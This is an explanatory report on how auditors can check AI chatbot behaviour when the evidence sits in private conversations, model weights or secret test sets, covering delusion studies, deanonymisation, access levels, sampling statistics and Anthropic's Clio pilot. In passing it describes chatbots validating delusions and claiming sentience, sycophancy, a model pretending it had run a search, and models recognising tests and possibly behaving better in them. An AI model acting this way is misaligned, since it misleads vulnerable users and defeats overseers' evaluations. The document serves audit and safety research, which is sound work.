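# Auditing AI Behaviour When the Evidence Is Private or Confidential

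## Why some evidence about AI behaviour cannot simply be handed over

In an AI audit, an auditor independent of the developer checks a claim about how an AI system behaves. The developer is the company that builds or runs the system, and the auditor may be a person or an organisation. Many claims can be checked without private evidence, since anyone can put questions to a public chatbot and score the answers. But some behaviour appears only in users' private conversations, and some claims can be checked only with parts of the model, or with test questions, that their owners will not share. For these cases, researchers have assembled cryptographic, statistical and institutional techniques that let an auditor learn from evidence without taking possession of it.

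An auditor may want to know whether a chatbot encourages its users' delusions. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) examines one such episode, with the user's permission. In a conversation of more than a million words, ChatGPT built up a man's belief that the fate of the world was in his hands. The transcript proves that this can happen, but to learn how often it happens, the auditor needs other users' conversations, which only the company has.

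Without access to confidential records, outside researchers have relied on chat logs and reports that people volunteered. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, recruited through public announcements and a support group and collected 391,562 messages from 19 users. The chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages. That figure cannot be generalised to other users, because the team left out logs that showed no sign of delusion. Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, studied 185 written reports of harm. Clinicians found delusional beliefs in 102 of them, and in 50 of those the chatbot had validated the beliefs. The reports came from people who wanted to report harm, and the researchers warn against inferring prevalence or cause from them.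 Neither study covers the wider population of users needed to calculate how common these problems are.

Only the developer has the usage totals needed to calculate how often a problem occurs. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of its weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At the 900 million weekly users that Morrin and colleagues cite for early 2026, that would be about 630,000 people a week. But this estimate describes the users, and auditors need to know how the chatbot behaves. OpenAI reported that an update had cut the rate of responses falling short of its own standards by 65% in recent traffic, but did not give the rate before or after. It also cautioned that with events this rare, small differences in measurement can change the numbers a lot, and outsiders cannot redo the count with a different definition.

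Anthropic (2026), the developer of the chatbot Claude, similarly says that outside researchers can use analyses that AI companies publish, which often focus on the companies' own questions, or public datasets, which are skewed towards casual use.

These conversations cannot simply be handed over, partly because the revealing ones are long. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) replayed real histories from 18 users to newer models. When they placed 350 earlier messages before an exchange about suicide, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. A possible reason, reported in *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), is that the chatbot's own earlier output was the strongest influence sustaining a delusion through a conversation. Moore and colleagues released only excerpts of up to 20 messages, which eight team members had helped to clean by hand. They withheld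 the longer versions because they could not reliably remove the identifying details.

### Who is harmed by a leak

Sharing a raw record, meaning a conversation or log entry as the company stored it, can harm the user who typed it and the relatives and colleagues it mentions. Deleting names gives less protection than it once did. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) used ordinary AI agents and web search on 24 interviews with scientists, taken from a de-identified dataset that Anthropic had released, and linked six to specific scientific works. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) later examined all 1,250 interviews in the dataset and verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. They also built 822 synthetic interviews around real people, so the correct identities were known. After they masked named entities, at least one AI attacker still identified 85.3% of a sample of transcripts that had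 been identified before masking. Neither figure carries over directly to chat logs. The people behind the synthetic interviews had all linked to web pages about themselves, which makes them easy to find, and the 3.4% counts only matches the researchers could verify. But a month of confiding in a chatbot probably gives an attacker more identifying detail than a single interview about AI at work.

The developer's own secrets are its code and its model's weights, the learned numbers that anyone with a copy can use to run the model. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, note that a developer could lose the money it spent on training and reveal design details that would help a competitor. The public could also be harmed, because details of a model's safeguards help people get round them, and someone might use a stolen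 model for purposes its developer would have blocked. They also list less respectable motives for secrecy. A developer may keep training data secret as a defence against copyright claims, or stay vague about model versions so that it can show auditors one and sell another. Outsiders cannot tell whether a developer is refusing access for good reasons or bad ones.

Auditors also have secrets, chiefly unpublished test questions. If these reach a model's training data, later scores measure memory. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, could write out 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a public programming test, with reference solutions that appeared nowhere in its input. Its average over 20 tests was 85.17, the highest of four models, but fell to 68.55, the lowest, with every leaked item marked wrong. HumanEval was already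 public, so a finding about another model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is more worrying. Given the task of harmonising a tune in the style of Bach and asked to list its instructions, it included four vocal ranges that were in the hidden grading tests but not in the task.

If an audit's test questions leak, the test becomes much less useful, which harms the auditor first and then everyone who relies on the scores. Questions about weapons or hacking may also be dangerous in the wrong hands. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, were concerned enough about leaks to test OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set of questions instead of the fully private one.

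### How much of the model an auditor sees

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines the usual terms for an auditor's access to a model, which come from software testing. With black-box access, the auditor chooses inputs and reads outputs, which is enough to replay a donated conversation and see the model's replies. Grey-box access adds limited internal information, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word. With those probabilities, an auditor could see that a model came close to endorsing a delusion without having to sample its reply many times. White-box access gives the auditor full access to the model, including its weights, the intermediate values it computes on its way to an answer, and the ability to train it further. The paper also describes "de facto" white-box access, which lets the auditor run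 any analysis but not copy the weights, and "outside-the-box" access to things such as code, training data and internal test results.

One paper argues that black-box testing is too weak for a rigorous audit, because no one can try more than a small fraction of the possible inputs and rare failures go undetected. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access because outputs are concrete evidence of how the system would behave in practice, whatever goes on inside. It defends this access only as the minimum, so the two positions are compatible. For the delusion question, black-box access provides much of what the auditor needs, because the question is about replies. But the auditor still lacks realistic input, because no level of model access, including white-box, comes with users' conversations.

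In practice, auditors get rather little access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that two outside evaluators had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not define the word. Charnock and colleagues propose to fill this gap with three levels of access, from AL1 (black-box access with minimal information) to AL3 (white-box access with comprehensive information). They treat the time allowed separately, which is reasonable because full access for three days may be less useful than partial access for a month.

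### When each side needs what the other is hiding

Bucknall and colleagues give the conflict between developer and auditor an exact form. Call the developer $M$ (for model owner) and the auditor $E$ (for evaluator). Each party $i$ knows a set of things $I_i$. Part of that is its private set $P_i$, which it wants to keep from the other side. Each party also has a required set $R_i$, drawn from what the *other* side knows. A privacy problem exists when

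$$P_M \cap R_E \neq \emptyset,$$

that is, when the auditor needs at least one thing that the developer wants to keep private. (The paper's verbal gloss on this condition swaps the two parties; the symbols give the sense used here.) The mirror-image condition is $P_E \cap R_M \neq \emptyset$. If both hold, the two have a mutual privacy problem.

Take the delusion audit. The developer holds the stored conversations $c$, the weights $w$ and a label $v$ for the model version that users actually get. It wants to protect $P_M = \{c, w\}$. The auditor has written 200 test conversations, $q$, and wants to keep them unpublished, so $P_E = \{q\}$. To answer its question the auditor asks for $R_E = \{c, v\}$. The developer, for its part, wants to be sure that the auditor stays within agreed limits, and the obvious way is to watch what it types, so $R_M = \{q\}$. The overlaps are then

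$$P_M \cap R_E = \{c\}, \qquad P_E \cap R_M = \{q\}.$$

Neither is empty, so the problem is mutual. The weights cause no conflict here because this auditor does not need them. The version label causes none either, because an arbitrary code can identify a version without describing it.

Changing what each side requires is better than having the auditor publish $q$, which would empty $P_E$ but let developers train on the test. The auditor does not need $c$ if it can learn the share of those conversations in which the chatbot endorsed a delusion, and the developer does not need $q$ if it has assurance that the queries stayed within bounds. If each side has reason to believe the fact it receives, these facts can replace $c$ and $q$, and both overlaps disappear.

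Not everyone agrees that auditors should keep their methods secret. After the evaluator now called METR tested one of its models, Anthropic said it could have helped more if it had known the details of the method. Bucknall and colleagues accept this, but reply that giving auditors deeper access would bring much of the same benefit with less harm to their independence. Their larger objection is that current practice protects only the developer. Auditors usually work through the developer's own servers and have to trust that nobody is logging their questions. Because most audits are voluntary, a developer that dislikes the terms can refuse to take part. The formal definition also covers only two parties, $M$ and $E$, so it leaves out the users who wrote $c$, who have the most to lose from a leak.

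### Four questions for any protective method

*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) offers a framework with room for more parties. A system has "structured transparency" to the extent that it enforces rules, set in advance, about who may know what, when, and what they may do with it. The paper traces the difficulty of doing this to three old problems, all of which arise in the delusion audit. Once the developer shares a conversation, it cannot control what the recipient does with the copy. The few relevant lines are mixed with details about the user's job, family and illness, and make little sense without them. If the two sides appoint a trusted reader, someone has to oversee that reader.

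The framework splits protection into parts that can fail separately. Four of them correspond to questions an auditor can ask about any proposed method.

| Question | Name in the framework | How the delusion audit could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Who sees the inputs? | Input privacy | Contractors read the conversations in order to count them |
| What do the outputs reveal? | Output privacy | A published category contains one user, whose family recognises the story |
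| Are the inputs genuine? | Input verification | The developer deletes the worst conversations before the count |
| Was the computation the agreed one? | Output verification | The developer counts with a laxer definition of "encourages" than the auditor approved |

A method can do perfectly on one row and badly on another. Even flawless encryption during the count does not protect a user who is the only person in a category, and someone may have selectively removed records before a carefully anonymised table was made. Trask and colleagues add a fifth part, flow governance, which covers who has the authority to change the rules. They also concede that the tools are morally neutral, because a company could use them to manipulate its users in perfect privacy.

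Six kinds of methods recur in work on private audits. To produce aggregate summaries, a model reads the conversations and releases only short descriptions of groups of them, with counts. Differential privacy adds noise to published figures so that including any one person's data can change them only slightly. A secure enclave is protected hardware that can run a confidential model on confidential questions. Structured access lets the auditor send approved queries to data or a model that stays with the developer. A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that it ran a computation correctly without revealing the secret inputs. A trusted intermediary is a third party that both sides allow to see what they will not show each other.

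Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, think the technical methods are mature enough that developers can no longer treat privacy, security or intellectual property as conclusive grounds for refusing access. Charnock and colleagues are more cautious and expect that the tools will have to handle large computations more efficiently and become easier to operate before anyone can rely on them at scale.

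## Deciding what evidence the audit question requires

An auditor who asks whether a chatbot encourages delusions could mean several things that require very different evidence. So the auditor should write down the exact claim before asking the developer for anything. Otherwise it may spend months negotiating for records it does not need, or get extensive access without being able to answer its question.

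The table words the finding of the delusion audit in five ways, with the least intrusive evidence that would be enough for each.

| Kind of claim | Example | Least intrusive sufficient evidence |
|---|---|---|
| It has happened | "The chatbot has endorsed a user's delusion." | One authentic transcript, shared with the user's consent |
| It happens at a given rate | "It does so in one conversation in 1,000." | A count over a random sample of real conversations, with the error rate of whoever or whatever did the counting |
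| It differs between groups | "It does so more often with teenagers than with adults." | The same count, split by age |
| It has a given cause | "Stored memories make it do so more often." | The same prompts run with and without realistic memories, through black-box access |
| An internal property produces it | "It does so because it tracks what the user wants to hear." | A measurement of that property inside the model, and a test of what happens when the auditor alters it; no copy of the weights |

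### What each claim commits the auditor to

If the claim is only that something has happened, the user's consent resolves most of the privacy problem, but the auditor still has to show that the transcript is genuine and means what it seems to mean. Moore and colleagues could draw on journalists' investigations of the real-life events behind some of their 19 users' chat logs. Their labelling model flagged 133 messages in which users seemed to express violent thoughts, but two researchers read them all and confirmed only 82. Software can find candidate cases, but a person should read any case that a finding relies on.

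An auditor reporting a rate must choose a denominator, and the choice can change how the finding sounds. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their ChatGPT histories. They found 15,555 conversations about health and had another model rate the safety of the replies. It rated 21.5% of the health conversations from India high-risk, but 58.3% of the users there who had asked about health had at least one such conversation. The auditor must also state the sampling frame, which is the full set of records from which it drew the sample, and what that set leaves out. It does not need to read the conversations itself if it has good reason to trust the count.

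A difference between groups can come from unequal treatment or from the groups asking different questions. In Nigeria, the judge model rated 27.7% of women's health conversations high-risk and 10.0% of men's. This supports the claim that women among these volunteers received risky advice more often, but it does not show that ChatGPT treats women worse. Women may have asked riskier questions, since 11% of their health conversations concerned a dependant, compared with 1% of men's. Unequal treatment is the more serious accusation, but an auditor can test for it without private records by sending the same question twice and changing only the user's gender.

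Real records can also mislead about causes. In the same data, the share of high-risk conversations rose with each main ChatGPT generation from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, in all four countries. Newer models may be less safe, or people may have begun to ask them harder questions. The pattern remained after adjustment for country and type of question, but Roy Chowdhury and Garimella say they cannot fully separate the effect of the model from that of the period when people used it. Giving each model the same conversations would separate the two. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, do something similar at OpenAI. They cut off a real conversation after one of the user's messages and have a different model write the next reply.

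Claims about internal properties are the hardest to support from outside, because different mechanisms can produce the same replies. A model might endorse a delusion because it tracks what the user wants to hear, or because it continues the story already in the conversation. Telling these apart requires inspecting the model's internals. Access to a model's written reasoning falls between access to its replies and access to its internals, and it may matter less than expected for estimating how often a model takes misaligned actions. When Williams and colleagues hid the reasoning from the model grading those actions, the average error in the estimated rates rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, but the difference was not statistically significant.

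### Why test prompts can give the wrong answer

Controlled prompts can settle some of these claims, but they may not remove the need for private records, because models often behave differently when the input includes a user's history. The best direct evidence of this concerns sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 American students use a study chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. The researchers then gave five models ten requests for personal advice, adapted from Reddit posts whose readers had decided that the poster was in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it did not even hint that the poster was in the wrong. Each model answered with no context, with a student's conversations as context, and with a short memory profile drawn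 from those conversations. The changes below are regression estimates in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic replies, no context | Change with real conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |

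An auditor who tested without context would have ranked Gemini the least sycophantic of the five models. With memory profiles, it was probably the second most sycophantic, at roughly 75%. The size of this effect does not carry over to other systems, because these are 2025 models and GPT 5.1 barely changed.

The study also shows how easy it is to misread the cause. As a control, Jain and colleagues filled the context with unrelated, machine-written conversations of the same length. Sycophancy still rose by 9 points for Gemini and 15 for Llama, which means that much of the apparent effect of a user's history came from having any long text before the question. The memory profiles came with an instruction to personalise the answer, which may also have increased sycophancy.

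Two later papers isolate the effect of memory more directly. *PersistBench* (2026) tested five models on 200 questions with and without stored memories. Removing the memories cut sycophancy substantially but left an average failure rate of about 30%. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) tested three memory systems and found sycophancy up to 40% higher than when the model had the earlier conversation in its input. The paper attributes this mainly to how these systems extract memories, which preserves a user's mistaken belief but drops the correction that came with it. The conversations were synthetic, so this kind of test needs no private data, but it cannot show how often real users' memories contain such errors.

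The same reply can receive a different safety rating when the rater has information about the user. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) had a model rate health and financial advice on a seven-point safety scale. Identical replies scored 5 when the model had no information about the user and 3 when it was told that the user was highly vulnerable. More realistic prompts did not close the gap, even when they included the facts that professionals considered most relevant.

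Those user profiles were invented, but Roy Chowdhury and Garimella repeated the comparison with real histories, using 5,657 health conversations whose users had earlier mentioned something relevant, such as an ulcer or a past operation. Given this history, the judge rated 13 to 17 percentage points more of the conversations high-risk, depending on the country. About a quarter of the conversations it had first rated safe turned out to be high-risk for the person asking. The rise was largest for fitness advice, which had looked fairly harmless without the history.

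In Kempermann and colleagues' study, scores for users of low vulnerability stayed at 5 or 6. This is evidence against the simplest version of the objection that a judge given a list of illnesses will mark everything down. However, no clinician rated the replies in either study, and both measured estimated risk rather than actual harm.

Developers can go further because they have access to users' conversations. Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations in a simulation to forecast how four GPT-5-series models would behave after release. They compared the forecasts with results from OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a test set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Among types of disallowed content whose rate in real use changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54%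 for the test set. For example, between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, disallowed replies about violent wrongdoing fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 in real use, but the failure rate on the test set rose from 1.8% to 4.1%.

For GPT-5.4, the forecasts did no better overall than assuming that nothing would change. They also underestimated, by a factor of 21, how often a model would use the browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search.

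One problem with test prompts is that models can distinguish them from real use. When asked to sort transcripts, GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from every group of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. In some alignment tests, the model's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 26.8% of samples, compared with 0.018% in real traffic. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real use, and an auditor who sees only the test can't determine whether this has happened.

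### What the substitutes leave out

Outsiders use public datasets, simulated users or donated conversations in place of a developer's traffic. The best-known public dataset is WildChat, whose users got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers publish their anonymised chats. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat instead of their private data, their estimates of real misbehaviour rates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. They correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, which is useful for a rough ranking. WildChat may work less well for other companies' models, since its conversations are with OpenAI's.

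For the delusion audit, WildChat's main weakness is that its conversations are short. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) compared it with complete histories from 300 donors. WildChat conversations averaged 1.7 exchanges, while the donated ones averaged 6.0. About 95% of WildChat users appear only once, so their chats cannot show a belief growing over weeks. At the other extreme, 837 heavy users, or 0.03% of the total, account for roughly 7% of the conversations, if the 300 of them whom the researchers sampled are typical. People who know strangers will read their chats may also leave out what the auditor is looking for.

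Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) found in *Clio* that many WildChat requests were for image-generation prompts, while coding and business tasks dominated on Claude. Anthropic had outside researchers test their questions on WildChat first, and some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic.

Simulated users, played by a language model, cost little and expose nobody's private conversations, but they are too easy to deal with. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun et al., 2026) compared 451 people playing customers in 165 customer-service tasks with 31 simulators. The AI agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators, which tended to be polite and to volunteer all the details at once. Telling one simulator to act more like a person made it less realistic overall. *Lost in Simulation*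 (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya et al., 2026) found that success rates varied by up to 9 percentage points with the choice of simulator, and that simulators were the least accurate stand-ins for speakers of African American and Indian English. The error may not run in the same direction in conversations about delusions. A simulator that never pushes back might drop a false belief at the first correction, where a real person would argue for hours.

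Donated conversations are real, but the donors select themselves. *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (2026) cites a study in which about 80% of people said they would donate data but only a third of those did, so about 27% of the whole group donated. Researchers then narrow the group further, as Karnam and colleagues did by requiring at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days. Donors can also withhold conversations. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) acknowledges that its participants could have left some out before uploading their histories.

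Some evidence suggests that this bias matters less than one might fear. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) compared 425 people who donated a further set of records with 342 who did not, and found that both groups had used ChatGPT about equally. But the researchers already had ChatGPT histories for everyone in the comparison, so the result reveals little about people who refuse at the first request. The direction of the bias depends on how participants are recruited. A call for people harmed by chatbots will overstate the rate of delusions. A general call may understate it, because someone who still believes that a chatbot has revealed a great secret has no reason to report a problem.

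### How many conversations are enough

Even a perfectly random sample can be too small. Suppose a behaviour occurs independently in each conversation with probability $p$. The chance that a sample of $n$ conversations contains no case is $(1-p)^n$. If the auditor finds none, the 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

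Finding no cases in 3,000 conversations puts an upper bound of about 0.1% on the rate. There could still be one case in every 1,000 conversations, which would mean 100,000 cases a day on a service with 100 million daily conversations.

The same formula gives the chance of finding at least one case, $1-(1-p)^n \approx 1-e^{-np}$. If a behaviour occurs in one in a million conversations, the chance of finding it in a sample of 250,000 is $1-e^{-0.25}$, or about 22%. That sample is roughly the size used in each study by Anthropic's outside partners. To raise the chance to 95%, the auditor would need about three million conversations.

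One case may not be enough to recognise a new kind of failure. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would reliably notice a new behaviour only if it appeared at least ten times, and allowed for up to ten new behaviours at once. With about 700,000 conversations, this put their detection threshold at 0.00286%, or one in 35,000. The simple formula would have given one in 233,000. They also note that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

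These figures assume that the grader makes no mistakes. Suppose the true rate is one in 10,000 and the grader wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000. In a sample of 250,000, it would flag about 25 real cases and 250 false ones, so the raw count would be about 11 times the true number. Missed cases make the problem look smaller than it is. If the grader catches only 80% of real cases, finding none in 3,000 gives an upper bound of 0.125%, not 0.1%.

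Conversations from the same person are not independent either. Three thousand conversations from 300 people, ten each, carry less information than 3,000 from different people. With a correlation of 0.2 between one person's conversations, the usual correction divides the sample size by $1 + (10-1)\times 0.2 = 2.8$. The effective sample size is then about 1,070, and the upper bound is nearer 0.3%.

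Comparing groups takes even more data. An auditor needs about 2,300 conversations per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 1% and 2% at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a difference between 0.1% and 0.2% takes about 23,500 per group.

Auditors can often review fewer conversations if they sample where the behaviour is likely and correct for the skew afterwards, as Williams and colleagues suggest for rare failures. If 1% of conversations contain nearly all the delusions, finding none in 3,000 conversations sampled from that 1% puts the overall rate below about 0.001%. This works only if the filter that selects the 1% misses very few delusions, and someone has to run it over all the traffic.

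### When to ask for more access

Before asking for more access, an auditor should be able to name the alternative explanation that the extra evidence could rule out. Suppose donated chats show a chatbot endorsing delusions in one conversation in 50. The obvious alternative explanation is that the donors are unusual. A count over a random sample of the developer's traffic could rule that out, whereas access to the model's weights would not help. If the count is zero, the grader may have missed the cases. Someone would then have to read a few hundred of the conversations it passed, ideally chosen from those most likely to contain a delusion, but the developer would have no reason to hand over the rest.

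Suppose instead that the chatbot endorses more delusions when its memory is on. The extra text might cause this regardless of what it says, as it partly did for Gemini and Llama. The auditor can check by replacing the memories with unrelated text of the same length, which requires only black-box access and a few volunteers. Requesting white-box access makes sense once the remaining explanations predict the same replies and differ only in what happens inside the model.

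## Surveying private conversations through a model that reads them

An auditor who needs a count from a developer's private conversations can get it from an aggregate summary written by a model. Anthropic's tool for this is Anthropic Insights, formerly called Clio. In 2026, three outside groups designed studies for it. Anthropic believes these were the first independent studies that outsiders had publicly run on an AI company's own usage data.

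### From a conversation to a count

The pipeline that Tamkin and colleagues described in 2024 starts with a random sample, which they drew in two ways. When they sampled whole conversations, each had the same chance of selection. When they sampled Claude's individual replies and kept one per conversation, longer conversations were more likely to be included, so a million-word conversation about a delusion was far more likely to enter the sample than a request for a recipe. An auditor who reports a rate such as "one conversation in 1,000" should state which method they used, because it affects what the rate means.

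Claude then answers a fixed set of questions, which Anthropic calls facets, about each conversation. Some facets have a yes-or-no answer, a category or a number, and the tool tallies these. Ordinary code can compute others, such as the number of messages. For open-ended facets, Claude writes a sentence or two and is instructed to leave out names, places and all other proper nouns. Suppose a user writes that the numbers on shop receipts carry messages meant for him, and Claude agrees. When asked what belief the assistant affirmed, Claude might write, "The assistant agreed that everyday numbers carry personal messages." Researchers can also put a screening question first, so that Claude answers a facet only for conversations that pass.

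Next, a smaller model turns each open-ended answer into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers. Sentences with similar meanings get similar lists, so an answer about hidden messages in licence plates would end up close to the one about receipts. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the embeddings into $k$ clusters. If $x_i$ is the embedding of answer $i$ and $\mu_j$ is the centre of cluster $j$, the algorithm looks for centres that make this sum small:

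$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{j} \lVert x_i - \mu_j \rVert^2$$

K-means clustering begins with provisional centres, assigns each answer to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its answers, and repeats until the clusters barely change. Someone has to choose the number of clusters, $k$, in advance, and every answer goes into a cluster even if it fits badly. Anthropic keeps its values of $k$ secret because abusers could use them to work out how much coordinated activity would go unnoticed without forming its own cluster.

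The tool drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. For each remaining cluster, Claude reads 50 answers from inside it and the 50 nearest answers from outside, then writes a two-sentence description and a name of at most ten words. The outside answers help Claude identify what is distinctive about the cluster. Claude also arranges the clusters into a hierarchy, from broad themes to specific ones. As a final privacy check, a model reads the descriptions and removes any cluster that contains private information. On the five-point scale in the 2024 paper, a detail that narrowed someone down to a few thousand people was acceptable.

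Tamkin and colleagues estimated the computing cost at $48.81 for 100,000 conversations, so cost alone should not stop a developer from running such a count.

### What the 2024 tests measured

In 2024, Anthropic's reviewers compared the tool's output with real conversations, which a small number of employees may read for limited purposes. They also ran the whole pipeline on synthetic conversations whose topics they knew.

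| What they tested | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of single conversations | 200 real conversations, half of them flagged as potentially harmful | 96% accurate |
| Ratings of harmfulness from 1 to 5 | The same 200 | Rank correlation of 0.84 with human ratings |
| Assignment to clusters | 5,904 assignments in 183 clusters | On average, 3% of a cluster's conversations did not clearly belong |
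| Whole pipeline, ordinary topics | 19,476 synthetic conversations | 94% in the right one of 20 categories |
| Whole pipeline, harmful topics | 19,488 synthetic conversations | 84% in the right one of 18 categories |

These are good results for sorting conversations by topic, and accuracy on the ordinary topics stayed above 92% in all 15 languages tested. The tests used Claude 3 and 3.5 models, and newer models would probably do better. Most errors in the summaries came from long conversations on several topics, where Claude left out some of the user's requests and tended to keep the more harmful ones. The synthetic conversations were probably easier to sort than real ones, since Claude wrote each one to fit a category.

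Claude and the reviewers ranked the conversations similarly by harmfulness (a correlation of 0.84). The correlation would be just as high if Claude had rated every conversation one point too severely, so it does not measure how many conversations are harmful.

### The 2026 pilot

In February 2026, Anthropic started working with three groups: the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. According to its appendix to *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), Anthropic chose them for their expertise and because it already had relationships with them and trusted them to cope with a rough first version.

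The groups chose their own research questions. Anthropic's contracts let it review their work on four grounds: users' privacy, information that could help people break its usage policies, its own confidential information, and the accuracy of the research. Otherwise the groups could publish what they liked, including findings inconvenient for Anthropic. The accuracy ground is the easiest to apply too broadly, because a developer could use it to dispute an unwelcome conclusion. Anthropic says the corrections it asked for were to descriptions of how the tool works.

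Each group wrote its facets with technical help from Anthropic's staff, then tried them out on WildChat, where it could read the conversations behind the results. The groups could revise their facets one last time before they went to Anthropic's legal and privacy teams. Anthropic then ran the tool on its own servers, at its own expense, and gave the groups the aggregate results. The groups had about 60 days to analyse the results and share a draft.

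The sampling frame covered people on Anthropic's Free, Pro and Max plans in April and May 2026, but excluded Team, Enterprise and API customers. This could be a serious gap for the delusion audit, because companion apps made by other companies would reach Claude through the API. METR's sample came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and included only users who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models.

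Before sharing the results, Anthropic's staff read every cluster description produced by the open-ended facets and edited or removed some of them.

| | Stanford | Oxford | METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | How people work with AI | How people feel while using Claude, and how that relates to its behaviour | How much time coding agents save |
| Sample | 249,834 Claude.ai conversations | About 250,000 Claude.ai conversations | About 250,000 Claude Code conversations |
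| Clusters redacted or removed | 1.9% | 3.33% | 1.8% |
| Share of conversations in them | 4.28% | 3.85% | 2.96% |

Oxford's figures exclude one facet, which Anthropic withdrew completely because it strongly suspected that a badly phrased question had produced misleading descriptions. Anthropic says it shared most descriptions of misuse but held back those that explained how users had got around its safeguards. It told the groups which clusters it had changed and why.

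*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives a different account of the redactions to Stanford's data, reporting that Anthropic removed fewer than 5% of conversations for violating its usage policies. The difference matters because an audit of harm would look for many of those conversations. Anthropic's version fits better with the final total of 249,834, unless the original sample was well above 250,000.

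### The early findings

The Stanford team found that 56% of tasks were at least "consequential", meaning they affected outsiders, were hard to undo or carried high financial or operational stakes. Anthropic's announcement gave this as "over half of Claude conversations", which is wrong because 34% of conversations contained no task to rate. The share of all conversations was about 37%. Similarly, the paper's abstract gives the rate of active teaching as 67% of conversations, but this is 67% of the 175,000 in which the user was trying to learn something, or 47% of the whole sample.

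Shao and colleagues found some friction, such as a misunderstanding or a wrong answer, in 49.7% of conversations. Users actively tried to recover in 78.7% of those conversations. In 72% of conversations, people led the work and Claude assisted.

In Oxford's early results, people were more positive when Claude was warm, and pushed back more when it refused or disagreed. These patterns are plausible, but Claude judged both sides of each conversation. If it tends to label the assistant as warm and the user as happy whenever an exchange is cheerful, some of the correlation comes from its labelling. Comparing the labels with what users themselves reported feeling would help to separate this effect from a real link.

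METR's preliminary results suggest that newer models save coders more time than older ones. Claude estimated how long each task would have taken without AI, and METR compared that estimate with the time actually taken. When METR tested the method on tasks from an earlier study with known completion times, Claude's estimates correlated with those times. The correlation supports the comparison between models more than the size of the saving. If Claude's estimates were all twice the true time, each model's time saving would look twice as large, but the ranking would not change.

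Oxford and METR were still writing up their studies when Anthropic announced the pilot. METR's *Notes*, a page of informal research updates, had no write-up by 16 November 2026.

### Why wrong labels are hard to notice

A badly phrased facet produces tidy descriptions with counts, just as a good one does. Researchers at Anthropic rework their questions many times over several weeks. The outside groups could not do this on real traffic because each new dataset would have needed another privacy review.

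Stanford's rehearsal shows how much the wording matters. For each facet, the team labelled ten WildChat conversations by hand and compared their labels with those of Claude Haiku 4.5. At first the model's labels matched theirs only 56% of the time. They rewrote the questions until the labels matched on all ten, which shows only that the new wording worked on those ten. Even if the labels also matched on ten new conversations, the error rate could still be as high as 26%, by the same formula that bounds a rate when a sample contains no cases.

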